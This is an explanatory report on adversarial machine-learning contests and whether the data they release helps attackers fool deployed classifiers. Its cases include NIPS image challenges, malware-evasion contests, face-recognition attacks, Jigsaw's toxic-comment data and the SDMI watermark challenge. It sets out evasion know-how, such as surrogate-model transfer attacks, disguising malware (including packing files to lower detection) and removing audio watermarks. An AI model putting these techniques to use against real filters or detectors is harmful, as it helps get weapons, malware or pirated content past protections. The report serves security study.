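# Adversarial competitions and shared test datasets as a source of validation data from deployed models

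## What validation data is and why an attacker wants it

Adversarial machine-learning competitions are public contests to attack a machine-learning system, for instance by making it misread an image or accept a harmful file. Companies and researchers run them to find weaknesses before criminals do. Organisers often give participants examples of the data they use to test the system. If the system is a product, or close to one, these may include data that outsiders could hardly get otherwise, and participants can keep it after the contest. Such examples can help someone fool the product, copy its model or work out how its owner built it.

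### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a company runs a second-hand marketplace and wants to keep weapons off it. Its staff collect 100,000 photographs from old listings and label each one "weapon" or "allowed". The company then trains an image classifier on them, using software that adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) until the output matches the labels on most of the photographs.

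A good score on those same photographs proves little, because a model can partly memorise its training data. So the company sets other photographs aside before training. It uses some of these, the validation data, for checks during development, such as which version does best or how strict the cut-off for "weapon" should be. It leaves the rest, the test data, untouched until the end, so that the developers' choices cannot inflate the final score. A common split is 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing. *TextBugger* (2018), a paper on fooling text classifiers, uses this split.

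Security researchers use these terms more loosely. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes validation data as the dataset for the "external validation" of a model, which is close to what others would call a test set. The distinction between validation and test sets hardly matters to an attacker, so "validation data" can mean any examples, usually labelled, that the owner keeps out of training and uses to check the model.

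### Adversarial examples, surrogate models and transfer

Once the company is satisfied with the classifier, it connects it to its website. The classifier is now a deployed model, meaning a trained model used in a product or service, whose internals outsiders cannot see. A seller who uploads a photograph learns only whether the site accepts it. Someone trying to list a knife wants the classifier to misclassify one particular photograph, which makes the classifier that person's target.

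The usual tool is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, give a formal definition. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph and y its correct label, with f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered photograph x′ for which

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two photographs and ε is the largest distance the attacker allows. Bose and colleagues take d to be the biggest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which most people would overlook.

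To find x′, the attacker looks for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. This is easy with the parameters in hand. The attacker can then calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by ε in the damaging direction at once:

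x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here ℓ is the loss and ∇ₓ ℓ is its gradient with respect to the photograph. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each step.

The knife seller does not have the parameters, but can train or download another model for the same job, called a surrogate model, calculate gradients on it, and upload the resulting photograph to the real site. The seller hopes the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also succeed against the site's model. Bitton and colleagues note that attacks often transfer, even between models with different algorithms, settings or training sets, as long as both perform the same task.

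How often attacks transfer from a surrogate model to the target depends a good deal on the data. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), a paper on systems that detect computer-generated speech, criticises earlier studies that reported high success after training the surrogate and the target on the same dataset, since many attacks would naturally transfer under those conditions. A real attacker seldom has the target's training data. Validation data is the next best option because it usually comes from the same source and is labelled by the same rules, even though the target did not train on it.

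### How hard each kind of access is to get

Bitton and colleagues, who work at Ben-Gurion University and the company NEC, separate what an attacker can access from what an attacker merely knows, such as the type of algorithm or the general task. They list eleven kinds of access. Applied to the marketplace, the list looks like this:

| Access to | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | Everything from the raw photographs to the finished model |
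| Model | The exact model that the site runs |
| Predictions | The model's outputs |
| Raw data | The photographs before the company processes them |
| Training data | The photographs on which the model trained |
| Labelled data | The "weapon" and "allowed" labels for those photographs |
| Validation data | The photographs that the company kept back for checking |
| Surrogate data | Similar photographs from elsewhere, such as a rival marketplace |
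| Score-based queries | The ability to submit a photograph and read off a probability, say 0.83 for "weapon" |
| Decision-based queries | The ability to submit a photograph and learn only the verdict |
| Sensor data | Control over what a camera records |

To find out how these compare, the researchers gave a questionnaire to eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity. In each question, the experts compared two items and rated which is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. Any expert whose own answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. The researchers then measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, a statistic that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The result was 0.75, and they count anything above 0.6 as strong.

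The experts rated the deployed model's file as the hardest item to get. They also rated training data, labels, validation data and predictions as difficult to get, and surrogate data and sensor data as easy.

A contest that publishes a model's validation data therefore makes it easy for attackers to get data that is otherwise hard to obtain. Signing up is easy, and the owner has already selected and labelled the data. This is an inference from the experts' ranking, which was about attackers in general and did not consider contests. The ranking also rests on the opinions of eight people, which do not measure how often such data gets out, however closely they agree.

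Validation data that is hard to get is not necessarily valuable. Bitton and colleagues describe 21 attack techniques, and none lists access to validation data as a requirement. (It comes up once, in an attack that corrupts training data, as an example of a clean dataset on which the attacker tries to make the model fail.) A transfer attack needs only surrogate data, some knowledge of the task and the data, and a very limited ability to submit inputs. It ranks among the most severe attacks in their scoring because it requires so little. Validation data therefore seems best understood as unusually good surrogate data. If photographs from a rival marketplace would work nearly as well, the contest has given an attacker little advantage.

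### Attacks without queries

Query access, the ability to send inputs to the target and see its outputs, can make up for a lack of data. Some attacks estimate the gradient from the target's verdicts alone, by submitting many variants of one photograph and noting which changes flip the verdict. But these attacks can take very many submissions, which the owner may notice or limit. Example data matters more to an attacker who cannot query the target at all.

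Researchers call this the no-box setting. The name plays on "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters, and "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker does not. Researchers disagree about what a no-box attacker has instead of the parameters.

Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker knows a family of models to which the target belongs (a broad type of neural network, say), has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, and can train a model from that family. The attacker cannot query the target, but they put no limit on the size of the dataset. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker much less. This attacker has neither the target's training data nor its outputs, only some samples that the target very probably classifies correctly. The paper expects these samples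 to be few, because an attacker with as many examples as the target trained on could build a close equivalent of it, and denying access to the training data would no longer be a meaningful restriction.

Which definition fits a contest depends on how much data it releases. If the marketplace released 50,000 labelled photographs, participants would have roughly the access that Bose and colleagues give their attacker. If it released two photographs per category, only the definition by Sun and colleagues would fit. This narrower definition is more useful for judging small releases. Under it, a no-box attack uses a few examples of the target's task, without the target's parameters, training data or outputs. Whether such attacks work was disputed, and Sun and colleagues argue that they can.

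### What outsiders can reach in practice

There is some survey evidence on how closed deployed models are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what third parties could access in one of their projects.

| | Closed to third parties | Open to third parties |
|---|---|---|
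| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| Model parameters | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

(The remaining respondents gave another answer or none.)

Almost a third of respondents, 32.8 per cent, let outsiders both submit inputs and see outputs while keeping the training data and the model closed. Another 25.1 per cent gave no access to anything. In 7.4 per cent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see outputs. About 16 per cent of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, a similar share set no limit, and the ranges in between were less common.

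These figures are self-reported, mostly by people at European and North American companies, and a quarter of the sample skipped at least one of the questions behind the combinations. Grosse and colleagues also use "test data" to mean the inputs a model receives once it is in use, so their figures do not cover access to held-out examples, which is the kind of access relevant to contests.

Still, the figures suggest that handing out validation data would matter most for systems that accept inputs but return no answer, or that allow only a few tries. An attacker with unlimited queries has less need of the data, and one who cannot submit anything has no way to deliver an adversarial example, short of placing an object in front of a camera. The marketplace would fall between these two cases if it blocked an account after three rejected photographs. Grosse and colleagues specifically note a lack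 of research on transfer in this kind of setting.

### From a contest to a product

For the marketplace, the whole route would run as follows.

1. The company holds a contest to test its weapon filter. So that participants can practise, it publishes 1,000 labelled photographs from its validation data.
2. A participant downloads them. The contest closes and the company switches off the contest version of the filter, but the participant still has the photographs.
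3. The participant downloads a public image model and trains it further on 900 of the photographs, keeping 100 back to check that this surrogate agrees with the company's labels.
4. The participant alters a picture of a knife until the surrogate classifies it as "allowed", then uploads it to the real marketplace.

Any of these steps can fail. The company may withhold the examples that matter. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest whose organisers scored practice rounds on a development set and the final round on a secret one. Released examples also become outdated. Bitton and colleagues point out that companies retrain deployed models on fresh data because the inputs change over time. Even if the photograph gets past the classifier, a human moderator may take the listing down.

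As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of someone using examples from an adversarial contest in this way against the deployed product they came from. Little can be concluded from this. Someone who has beaten a weapon filter has little reason to publish the method, and the company may never learn where the attacker's data came from. Alternatively, attackers may have had easier options.

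Parts of the route have precedents. Adversa AI, which organised an image contest, describes prize-winners who developed attacks on their own surrogate model and transferred them to the hidden contest model. This is a precedent for the middle of the route, although the target was not a product.

The closest case involving a product is an experiment on Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) identifies Google and its sister company Jigsaw as the makers. Jigsaw's name was also on a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, in which participants built classifiers for toxic Wikipedia comments. The contest description, preserved in a GitHub copy titled *toxic comments classification*, mentions Perspective's current models and the hope of improving on them. The data is still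 easy to find. TensorFlow hosts a version that includes the test labels, which were released after the contest, and Jigsaw lists a dataset from another Kaggle contest on Perspective's site.

In *TextBugger*, researchers took 12,630 toxic and 12,630 harmless comments from the contest data and trained three classifiers of their own on 80 per cent of them. They then made small edits to comments from the test portion, such as swapping two letters or replacing an "o" with a zero, to change their classifiers' output. This worked for 82.5 to 94.8 per cent of comments, depending on the classifier. Of the comments edited using the simplest classifier, 38.1 per cent also succeeded against Perspective, compared with 26.4 and 23.1 per cent of those edited using the two neural networks. The success rate was 60.1 per cent when the researchers instead queried Perspective while choosing their edits.

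So contest data helped produce attacks that worked on the contest host's own product, and preparing them took no queries to it. But the contest was for building better classifiers, not attacks, and nothing shows that the comments were Perspective's validation data. They may even have been training data. Perspective classified 98.7 per cent of the unedited comments correctly, compared with 88.5 to 93.5 per cent for the researchers' own classifiers. One might expect such a gap if Perspective had been trained on these comments or very similar ones. The researchers also did not try a surrogate trained on unrelated comments, so their results don't show how much of the 38.1 per cent was due to Jigsaw's data.

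Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Security*, disguised malware to get it past the machine-learning detectors in a contest. These finished attacks also bypassed real antivirus engines, which detected them less often than the original programs. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, a participant's account, the contest's 2020 edition gave contestants 50 malware samples. These were files to disguise, not examples for training a surrogate model.

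The voice researchers, Kassis and Hengartner, attacked a commercial product with a method that needs no data from its owner. The experiments in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* used ASVspoof2019, a public dataset from a research challenge on fake speech, and assumed an attacker without access to the target's training data. Their later paper, *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, presents a practical attack of this kind. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports that they tested the voice authentication in Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, and had a 10 per cent success rate in one four-second attack and over 40 per cent in less than thirty seconds. An attacker who can achieve this with public data has less reason to wait for a company to release its own.

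## How competitions hand examples to participants

In the marketplace example, the company published 1,000 photographs from its own validation data. Few real contests work like this. Some organisers publish practice images and withhold the scored ones. Others hand over the exact files that participants must disguise, or let participants submit attempts and see the answers. In most cases someone built or picked the target for the contest, so the examples reveal little about any product. Jigsaw's contests on toxic comments are an exception because Jigsaw also runs a product that does the same job.

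### Practice images and a secret test set

Google Brain organised a contest for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). Some teams wrote programs that alter photographs so that an unknown classifier mislabels them, and others wrote classifiers meant to withstand these changes. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers wanted images that had never appeared in a public dataset. They collected new ones, had an existing classifier label them with the categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then checked the labels by hand.

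Participants received 1,000 of these images at the start, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. Teams uploaded their programs. The organisers then ran every attack on every image and showed the altered images to every defence. They scored an attack a that could aim for any wrong label as follows:

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) ≠ y_k]

Here D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, I_k is the k-th image and y_k is its correct label. The square brackets equal 1 if defence d misclassifies the altered image and 0 otherwise. The score is an attack success rate in which each attempt is one altered image shown to one defence. The best attack reached 78 per cent. The organisers also limited how far a program could change each pixel, picking the limit for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

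Before the deadline, teams could enter three practice rounds, which the organisers scored on the 1,000 released images. An attack program could not send trial images to the classifiers it would face, so it had to rely on transfer.

The released images probably did not help much with this. The team that won both attack tracks calculated gradients on eight existing image classifiers for its main attack, and it trained its winning defence on 20,000 images from ImageNet's public training set. Another 1,000 images of the same kind were therefore mainly useful for checking that a program worked. They would have been far more useful if ImageNet had been private, because they would then have been the participants' best evidence of the categories and the image format.

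### A limited number of queries

The following year's contest offered fewer images and more feedback. Setting out the organisers' plan in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue that the 2017 defences faced an easy test, because a general-purpose attack is much easier to resist than one that can probe the model and adapt to it. They therefore let each attack program send a model up to 1,000 inputs of its own choice for every image, a limit also given in the rules on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. The model returned only a category for each input. This was meant to resemble real applications, which do not show attackers their gradients or confidence values.

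Models in this contest were supposed to train on Tiny ImageNet, a public set of 100,000 small images in 200 categories. The organisers collected 5,000 further images themselves. They planned to release 500 for development and hold back 4,500 for scoring, including 500 for the final round alone. They also published three baseline models with all their parameters, so that participants could practise on models they could inspect.

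The attack program ran on the organisers' servers in a closed network, where it received the answers to its 1,000 queries and could communicate only with the model it was attacking. Participants could submit one entry a day in each track and got a score back. The closed network was presumably meant to stop them from saving the answers and training a surrogate model on them, as someone with 1,000 queries to a real product could do.

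In another respect, the contest was more lenient than a product would be, because its rules required each classifier to judge every image without any memory of earlier ones. The marketplace could notice 1,000 nearly identical knife photographs from one account and block the account, whereas a model in the contest had to keep answering until the limit.

### The files that participants must disguise

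A series of malware contests that began in 2019 gave participants the inputs they had to alter. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the first edition, in which participants received 50 malicious Windows programs and three open-source malware detectors, with the detectors' code and parameters. They had to modify the programs so that the detectors would classify them as harmless. This is harder than altering an image, because changing a single byte can break a program, and broken programs did not count. One of the organisers reports in MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* that about 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector.

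Fifty malicious files are poor training data for a surrogate model, because a model also needs harmless programs to learn the difference. Participants do know that the target detects all fifty. In 2019 the organisers ensured this by adjusting the detectors' thresholds until they flagged every file. As a result, two of the three detectors also flagged more than half of all harmless programs. A detector with that many false alarms would be unusable on a real computer, so evading it is weak evidence that an attack would evade a product.

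The 2020 edition gave participants much less access. They again received 50 files, but only one of the three detectors. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* explains that only the developers of the other two knew how they worked. The organiser chose files that all three detectors flagged. Participants submitted their altered files through an online interface and learned only whether each detector flagged them, as Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) had announced.

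The organisers did not cap queries, but if two participants tied, the one who had used fewer won. According to CUJO AI, people then submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious. The detectors checked files only 5,654 times during the contest. About 60 people registered, and five of them got past at least one detector.

Teams could also learn about a hidden target legitimately, by submitting their own detector in the contest's first round. Two teams managed to submit one. Ceschin and Botacin, who won the attack round, had built one of the detectors they then had to fool. CUJO AI recommended the same approach to the next year's participants.

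Like Ceschin and colleagues, two organisers found that disguised files can get past commercial products too. MRG Effitas reported that adding sections from harmless programs to a malicious one could fool some commercial machine-learning engines that had caught the original. CUJO AI uploaded ten of the 2020 files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 79 per cent of the engines flagged the originals and 62 per cent flagged the winners' versions. When CUJO AI instead packed the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, a common compression program, the average fell to 53 per cent. So for these ten files, an attacker could have evaded more engines with WinRAR than with the winners' changes, at least against scanners that do not run the file.

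### Photographs with a score for every attempt

The 2022 edition of the same series included a face-recognition challenge. In Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition*, the organiser says that participants received photographs of ten website users, numbered 0 to 9. They had to alter each photograph so that the system would mistake the person for each of the other nine, for a total of 90 attacks.

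For every submission, the system returned two numbers between 0 and 1. "Confidence" was the probability it gave to the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. "Stealthiness" was the similarity between the altered photograph and the original. An attack succeeded if that person got the highest probability of the ten people and stealthiness was at least 0.5.

Scores like these help an attacker much more than a bare verdict, because they show whether a small change was an improvement even while the attack is still failing. In *Face Pasting Attack*, Bunzel and Graner (2022) describe using such scores to take third place. They pasted part of one person's face into another person's photograph, and a search program adjusted its position, size, angle and transparency to raise the scores. With 200 queries for each of the 90 attacks (18,000 in all), their confidence scores totaled almost 90 out of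 a possible 90. A first success took fewer than eight queries on average.

The prize-winners who used surrogate models could do most of the work on their own computers. One of them, Jérôme Rony, got nearly the same total confidence with only a few hundred requests, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022*. Bunzel and Graner also tried a surrogate, a publicly available face-recognition model, but the resulting photographs failed. The contest system's confidence in the intended person averaged 0.0037 and never exceeded 0.22.

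One possible reason for the difference is cropping. The contest system located the face in a photograph, cropped the image to it and processed only that part. Bunzel and Graner prepared their attack on a single crop made by their own software, while Rony's method averaged over many crops so that the attack would work wherever the system cropped. Adversa AI's announcement describes the cropping in one sentence, which may have been as useful to participants building a surrogate as the ten photographs were.

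Participants in the face challenge sent millions of requests, far more than the 5,654 checks in the 2020 malware contest. The two contests had different tasks and incentives. The main ranking in the face challenge was based on confidence, with stealthiness used only to break ties, so participants had little reason to limit their queries.

A face-recognition contest held in Moscow in 2018 gave even more detailed feedback. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019), a paper by the winning team, says that participants got a system that converted each photograph into a list of 512 numbers. Face-recognition systems compare faces using such lists, which should be similar for two photographs of the same person. A login page would have no reason to show users these numbers, but an attacker who sees them can measure, after each change to a photograph,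 how far its list still is from another person's.

### Ready-made attacks

In some contests, the organisers make the attacks and participants defend against them. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, describes one that was part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In one track, participants built detectors to distinguish attacked photographs from clean ones. In the other, they built face-recognition models meant to keep working under attack.

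The organisers gave participants clean photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, together with attacked versions made by ten methods. For the detection track, each image had the label "clean" or "adversarial". The organisers made the attacks on ArcFace, a public face-recognition model that was not used in scoring, and published their attack software. They received ten requests for the data.

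The organizers kept the test set private. It contained 264,000 attacks on good-quality images similar to visa photographs, and three of its four attack methods did not appear in the released data. Participants therefore knew roughly what the test photographs looked like, but not which attacks to expect.

This kind of release could reveal a product's defences, but not its customers or training photographs. If a company trained its attack detector on a published set of ten methods, an attacker could look for an eleventh. One of the new methods in the private test simply drew a grid of black lines over the face. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, one team's detector scored 0.77 on this attack, compared with 0.99 over all attacks. The grid also fooled the models in the other track in 54 to 73 per cent of comparisons between an attacked photograph and a clean one of the same person.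 A human guard would notice the lines immediately, so the grid only helps an attacker where no one looks at the picture.

### Products and stand-ins

Most of the targets were stand-ins, meaning models that someone built or selected for a contest and that no customer relies on. None of these organisers identified the target as a deployed model. In the two NIPS contests, participants supplied most of the targets. Endgame, the security company behind the 2019 malware contest, sold a machine-learning antivirus engine called MalwareScore, but the contest used open-source detectors. Elastic, which Endgame has since joined, calls none of them "production-worthy".

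Organisers sometimes say explicitly that a model was built for the competition. When the malware series added a track on phishing websites, Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced that CUJO AI had built the phishing detectors for this competition only. The 2022 face challenge is less clear. Adversa AI introduced it with a story about an internet company that wants its users to log in with their faces and asks for help before the launch. But the announcement puts this under "Story" and names no company, and Adversa AI's own team prepared the challenge, so the model seems much more likely to be a stand-in than a product.

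When the target is a stand-in rather than a product, the released examples cannot directly expose a product's validation data. If the examples also come from a public collection, as in the IJCB contest, an attacker could have downloaded the same images without entering. The remaining risk is indirect. For instance, if CUJO AI had trained its contest detectors on the same web pages as its commercial ones, a page that fooled the contest detectors might well fool the commercial ones. Microsoft did not say in its announcement what data the contest detectors were trained on.

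A contest's realism is therefore separate from its potential to leak data. The 2018 NIPS contest used models that imitated a real product's answers quite closely, but no one used those models outside the contest. A company can also give away data closely related to its product in a contest that involves no attacks.

### Jigsaw's contests and the Perspective service

Jigsaw gave participants datasets of online comments in three contests on Kaggle. According to Jigsaw, the first dataset contained about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the second about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The third contest, in 2020, reused these comments and asked participants to build a classifier that works in several languages.

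Neither collection consisted of comments that publishers had sent to Perspective for scoring, but the labels were closer to what Perspective produced. According to TensorFlow, each comment in the first dataset has a yes-or-no label for toxicity and for five subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. The labels follow the majority of the annotators. Perspective returned scores for nearly the same categories. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* shows decimal labels for the second dataset, which allow finer distinctions between comments.

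The labels also show how Jigsaw's annotators applied the categories, whose names were already public. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the annotators' instructions differed from the official definition of toxicity. The official definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, while the instructions accepted either condition on its own. For example, a crude insult about a politician that was unlikely to make anyone leave would not meet the official definition, but an annotator could label it toxic for rudeness alone.

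An attacker who collected comments elsewhere and labelled them by the official definition would therefore label some of them differently from Perspective. Common sense would not have been reliable either. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey in which only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content as 90 per cent likely to be toxic. Thousands of examples labelled by Jigsaw's own rules would help the attacker match Perspective's labels more closely.

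Evidence also suggests that Jigsaw trained its models on data like this. When Jigsaw released the annotators' individual ratings for the Civil Comments data, VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that such datasets underpin its products, including Perspective. Jigsaw says in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that it publicly shared training data, evaluations and benchmarks for its models. This makes it more likely that the contest comments included training data for Perspective, although neither source specifies which comments went into which version.

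By 2022 the connection was weaker. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran et al., 2022) describes the model that Jigsaw was then putting into service. Its main training set had 38 million records, more than 200 times as many as the first contest dataset. These were comments from live traffic that Perspective's clients had submitted without opting out of storage, and human annotators labelled them. Jigsaw kept this set private, along with a further 1.3 million records for evaluation. The researchers call performance on those evaluation records the most important measure for comparing their models.

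Those 1.3 million records fully count as validation data from a deployed model, but Jigsaw did not hand them out in a contest. Lees and colleagues also used the 2020 contest data as a public benchmark, training a separate version of the model on it to compare the design with others, including the contest's winning entries. Someone with the contest data could repeat that comparison but would not learn how the production version handles real traffic.

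Contest data also lost value as the service changed. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known collection of text snippets, and the number of snippets counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent.

### What each release disclosed

| Contest | What participants received | Feedback | Target | What the release disclosed |
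|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 1,000 images | Scores in three practice rounds | Stand-ins, mostly from other teams | Image format and categories, which were already public |
| NIPS 2018 | 500 images and three baseline models | A category for each query, up to 1,000 per image, sent to the attack program | Stand-ins, mostly from other teams | Image format and 200 categories, already public |
| Malware 2019 | 50 malicious files and three detectors with parameters | Unlimited, since participants could run the detectors themselves | Open-source stand-ins | The detectors themselves, and files that they all detect |
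| Malware 2020 | 50 malicious files and one of three detectors | Flagged or not flagged; fewer queries won ties | Stand-ins, two of them from participants | Files that all three detectors flag, but no harmless ones |
| Face recognition 2022 | Photographs of ten users | Confidence and stealthiness for every attempt | Probably a stand-in | File format, the ten identities and, through the announcement, the cropping step |
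| IJCB 2025 | Clean and attacked faces, plus attack software | Results on a private test set | Participants' own models | Ten attack methods and the general style of the test photographs |
| Jigsaw's first two contests | About 160,000 and two million labelled comments | Test labels for the first, after it closed | None to attack, but the organiser ran a similar product | Label set and the way annotators applied it |

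Most entries in the last column omit class balance, the share of examples in each category. Class balance can be useful to an attacker, because a model built for data with one weapon in 10,000 photographs may have a very different cut-off from one built for data with one in ten. But the malware contests released only malicious files, and the IJCB organisers deliberately balanced clean and attacked images. These proportions were the organisers' choice and don't show how often a product encounters each category.

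Even Jigsaw's data would have been misleading on this point. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective's scores were scaled to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, which does not match the proportions on real websites. Each website using Perspective then had to choose its own cut-off. An attacker could not have found that cut-off in a Kaggle file and would have had to post comments to see which ones disappeared.

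### What becomes public afterwards

A secret test set may stay secret only until the contest ends. Brendel and colleagues planned to release the evaluation images on the day of the results. Their plan also required teams to publish their code to enter the final round, which would make the hidden targets public too. Jigsaw also released the test labels from its first contest. An attacker who waits can get more than the participants had, without registering.

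The rules of the malware contests required winners to publish their methods. CUJO AI also listed digital fingerprints of ten original files and of the winners' versions. Anyone with access to a malware collection can use a fingerprint to search for the matching file, although the fingerprint does not contain the file itself.

The largest public release of data about Perspective was made outside a contest. Hartmann and colleagues published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that it could still be studied after the service closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until 31 December 2026. Contest participants had received human labels, which only approximate the product's outputs. This release contains the actual outputs, although the service will soon be unavailable to attack.

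## Watermark contests in which released samples exposed the technology

Most of the contests described so far revealed little about any product, but contests to remove watermarks have revealed more. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in music or an image to mark its origin, and a program called a detector checks for it. Every marked file contains the signal, so organisers who release marked files also release traces of the technology. In 2000, participants in a music contest used a few short audio files to work out how one watermark operated. The music industry then objected that a company was already selling it.

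### The music challenge of 2000

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of about 180 companies in music, electronics and software, wanted music players to refuse pirated songs. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues understood the plan to be to put a watermark in each song and have players reject marked songs that compression had degraded. This would catch CD tracks that someone had compressed for sharing.

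SDMI was considering six technologies, labelled A to F, and in September 2000 it gave the public three weeks to attack them. Four of them (A, B, C and F) were watermarks. For each of these, participants received three clips, each two minutes long:

1. an unmarked song
2. the same song with the watermark
3. a different song with the watermark

The task was to produce a version of the third clip that sounded the same but had no detectable watermark. Participants got no documentation, marking software or detector. They could upload attempts to an online checking service, which SDMI called an "oracle", to learn whether they had passed.

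Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, formed a team of nine researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Declaration of Edward Felten*, a sworn statement for a later court case, Felten (2001) describes how the team first tested the checking service. They uploaded a clip with perfect sound and an intact watermark, then one with poor sound and no watermark. The service rejected both, so an accepted clip must have lost its watermark and still sounded good enough.

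### Subtracting the original from the marked copy

The first two clips were probably the most useful thing SDMI released. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, and a simple watermark might add the same small pattern to the numbers in every song. With four numbers from each clip, an attack would look like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, unmarked | 120 | 64 | 200 | 33 |
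| Clip 2, marked | 123 | 62 | 200 | 36 |
| Difference (clip 2 − clip 1) | +3 | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Clip 3, marked | 83 | 148 | 90 | 213 |
| Clip 3 minus the difference | 80 | 150 | 90 | 210 |

The last row is the unmarked version of the third clip, which the participant never received. The attacker does not need to know what the pattern means, and a secret key that produces the same pattern for every song does not prevent the attack. But if each song has its own key, subtracting the second clip's pattern leaves the third clip's watermark in place and adds another disturbance.

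Subtraction also fails if the watermark depends on the content. Suppose it raises every number by 2 per cent, so that 100 and 200 in the first clip become 102 and 204 in the second. The differences are +2 and +4. If the third clip has 204 and 102 in those places, subtracting gives 202 and 98 instead of the original 200 and 100. Dividing by 1.02 would have recovered the original numbers. So a pair can reveal a content-dependent watermark too, if the attacker finds the right kind of rule.

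### How the group worked out Technology A

Technology A turned out to need division. Plain subtraction showed little because the marked clip also had a slowly varying phase distortion, which shifts the timing of the sound waves slightly. The researchers therefore cut the clips into short frames, calculated the frequencies in each frame, and divided the marked version by the original:

H(ω) = W(ω) / O(ω)

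Here O(ω) is the original sound at frequency ω, W(ω) is the marked sound, and H(ω) is the marking process's effect on that frequency. They divided the frequencies of the third clip by H and turned the result back into sound. The checking service accepted it, so they could now remove the watermark without understanding it.

They then looked at H itself and saw a regular ripple between 8,000 and 16,000 hertz. A ripple like this points to an echo, which is a faint, delayed copy of the music added to itself. If the copy has strength a and delay d, then

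|H(ω)| = |1 + a · e^(−iωd)|

At some frequencies the copy reinforces the original and at others it partly cancels it. The spacing of the ripples gives the delay.

Craver and colleagues found pairs of echoes whose delays changed about every fiftieth of a second. This was specific enough for a patent search, which turned up a matching scheme in a US patent awarded to Aris, a company that had become part of the watermarking firm Verance. The patent also suggested that the delays came from a fixed set. They then measured six delays in the clips, between 0.5 and 1.75 milliseconds, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 frames, or roughly three times a second. They believed this pattern was the secret key. It remained unclear what message the echoes carried.

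### The other technologies

The pairs for B and C were easier to interpret. In B, parts of the marked song had narrow gaps around 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, which the group filled with random values. In C, subtraction showed short bursts around 1,350 hertz. The group defeated this watermark in one attack by shifting the pitch about a quarter-tone and in another by filtering out the frequencies around the bursts.

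To attack F, the researchers stretched and squeezed the song's timing by up to 0.6 milliseconds. They had developed this trick while studying the distortion in Technology A, so samples of one company's technology helped them defeat another's. The checking service accepted their attacks on all four watermarks. Some dispute remained about sound quality, although both attacks on C also passed a listening test that SDMI held after the contest.

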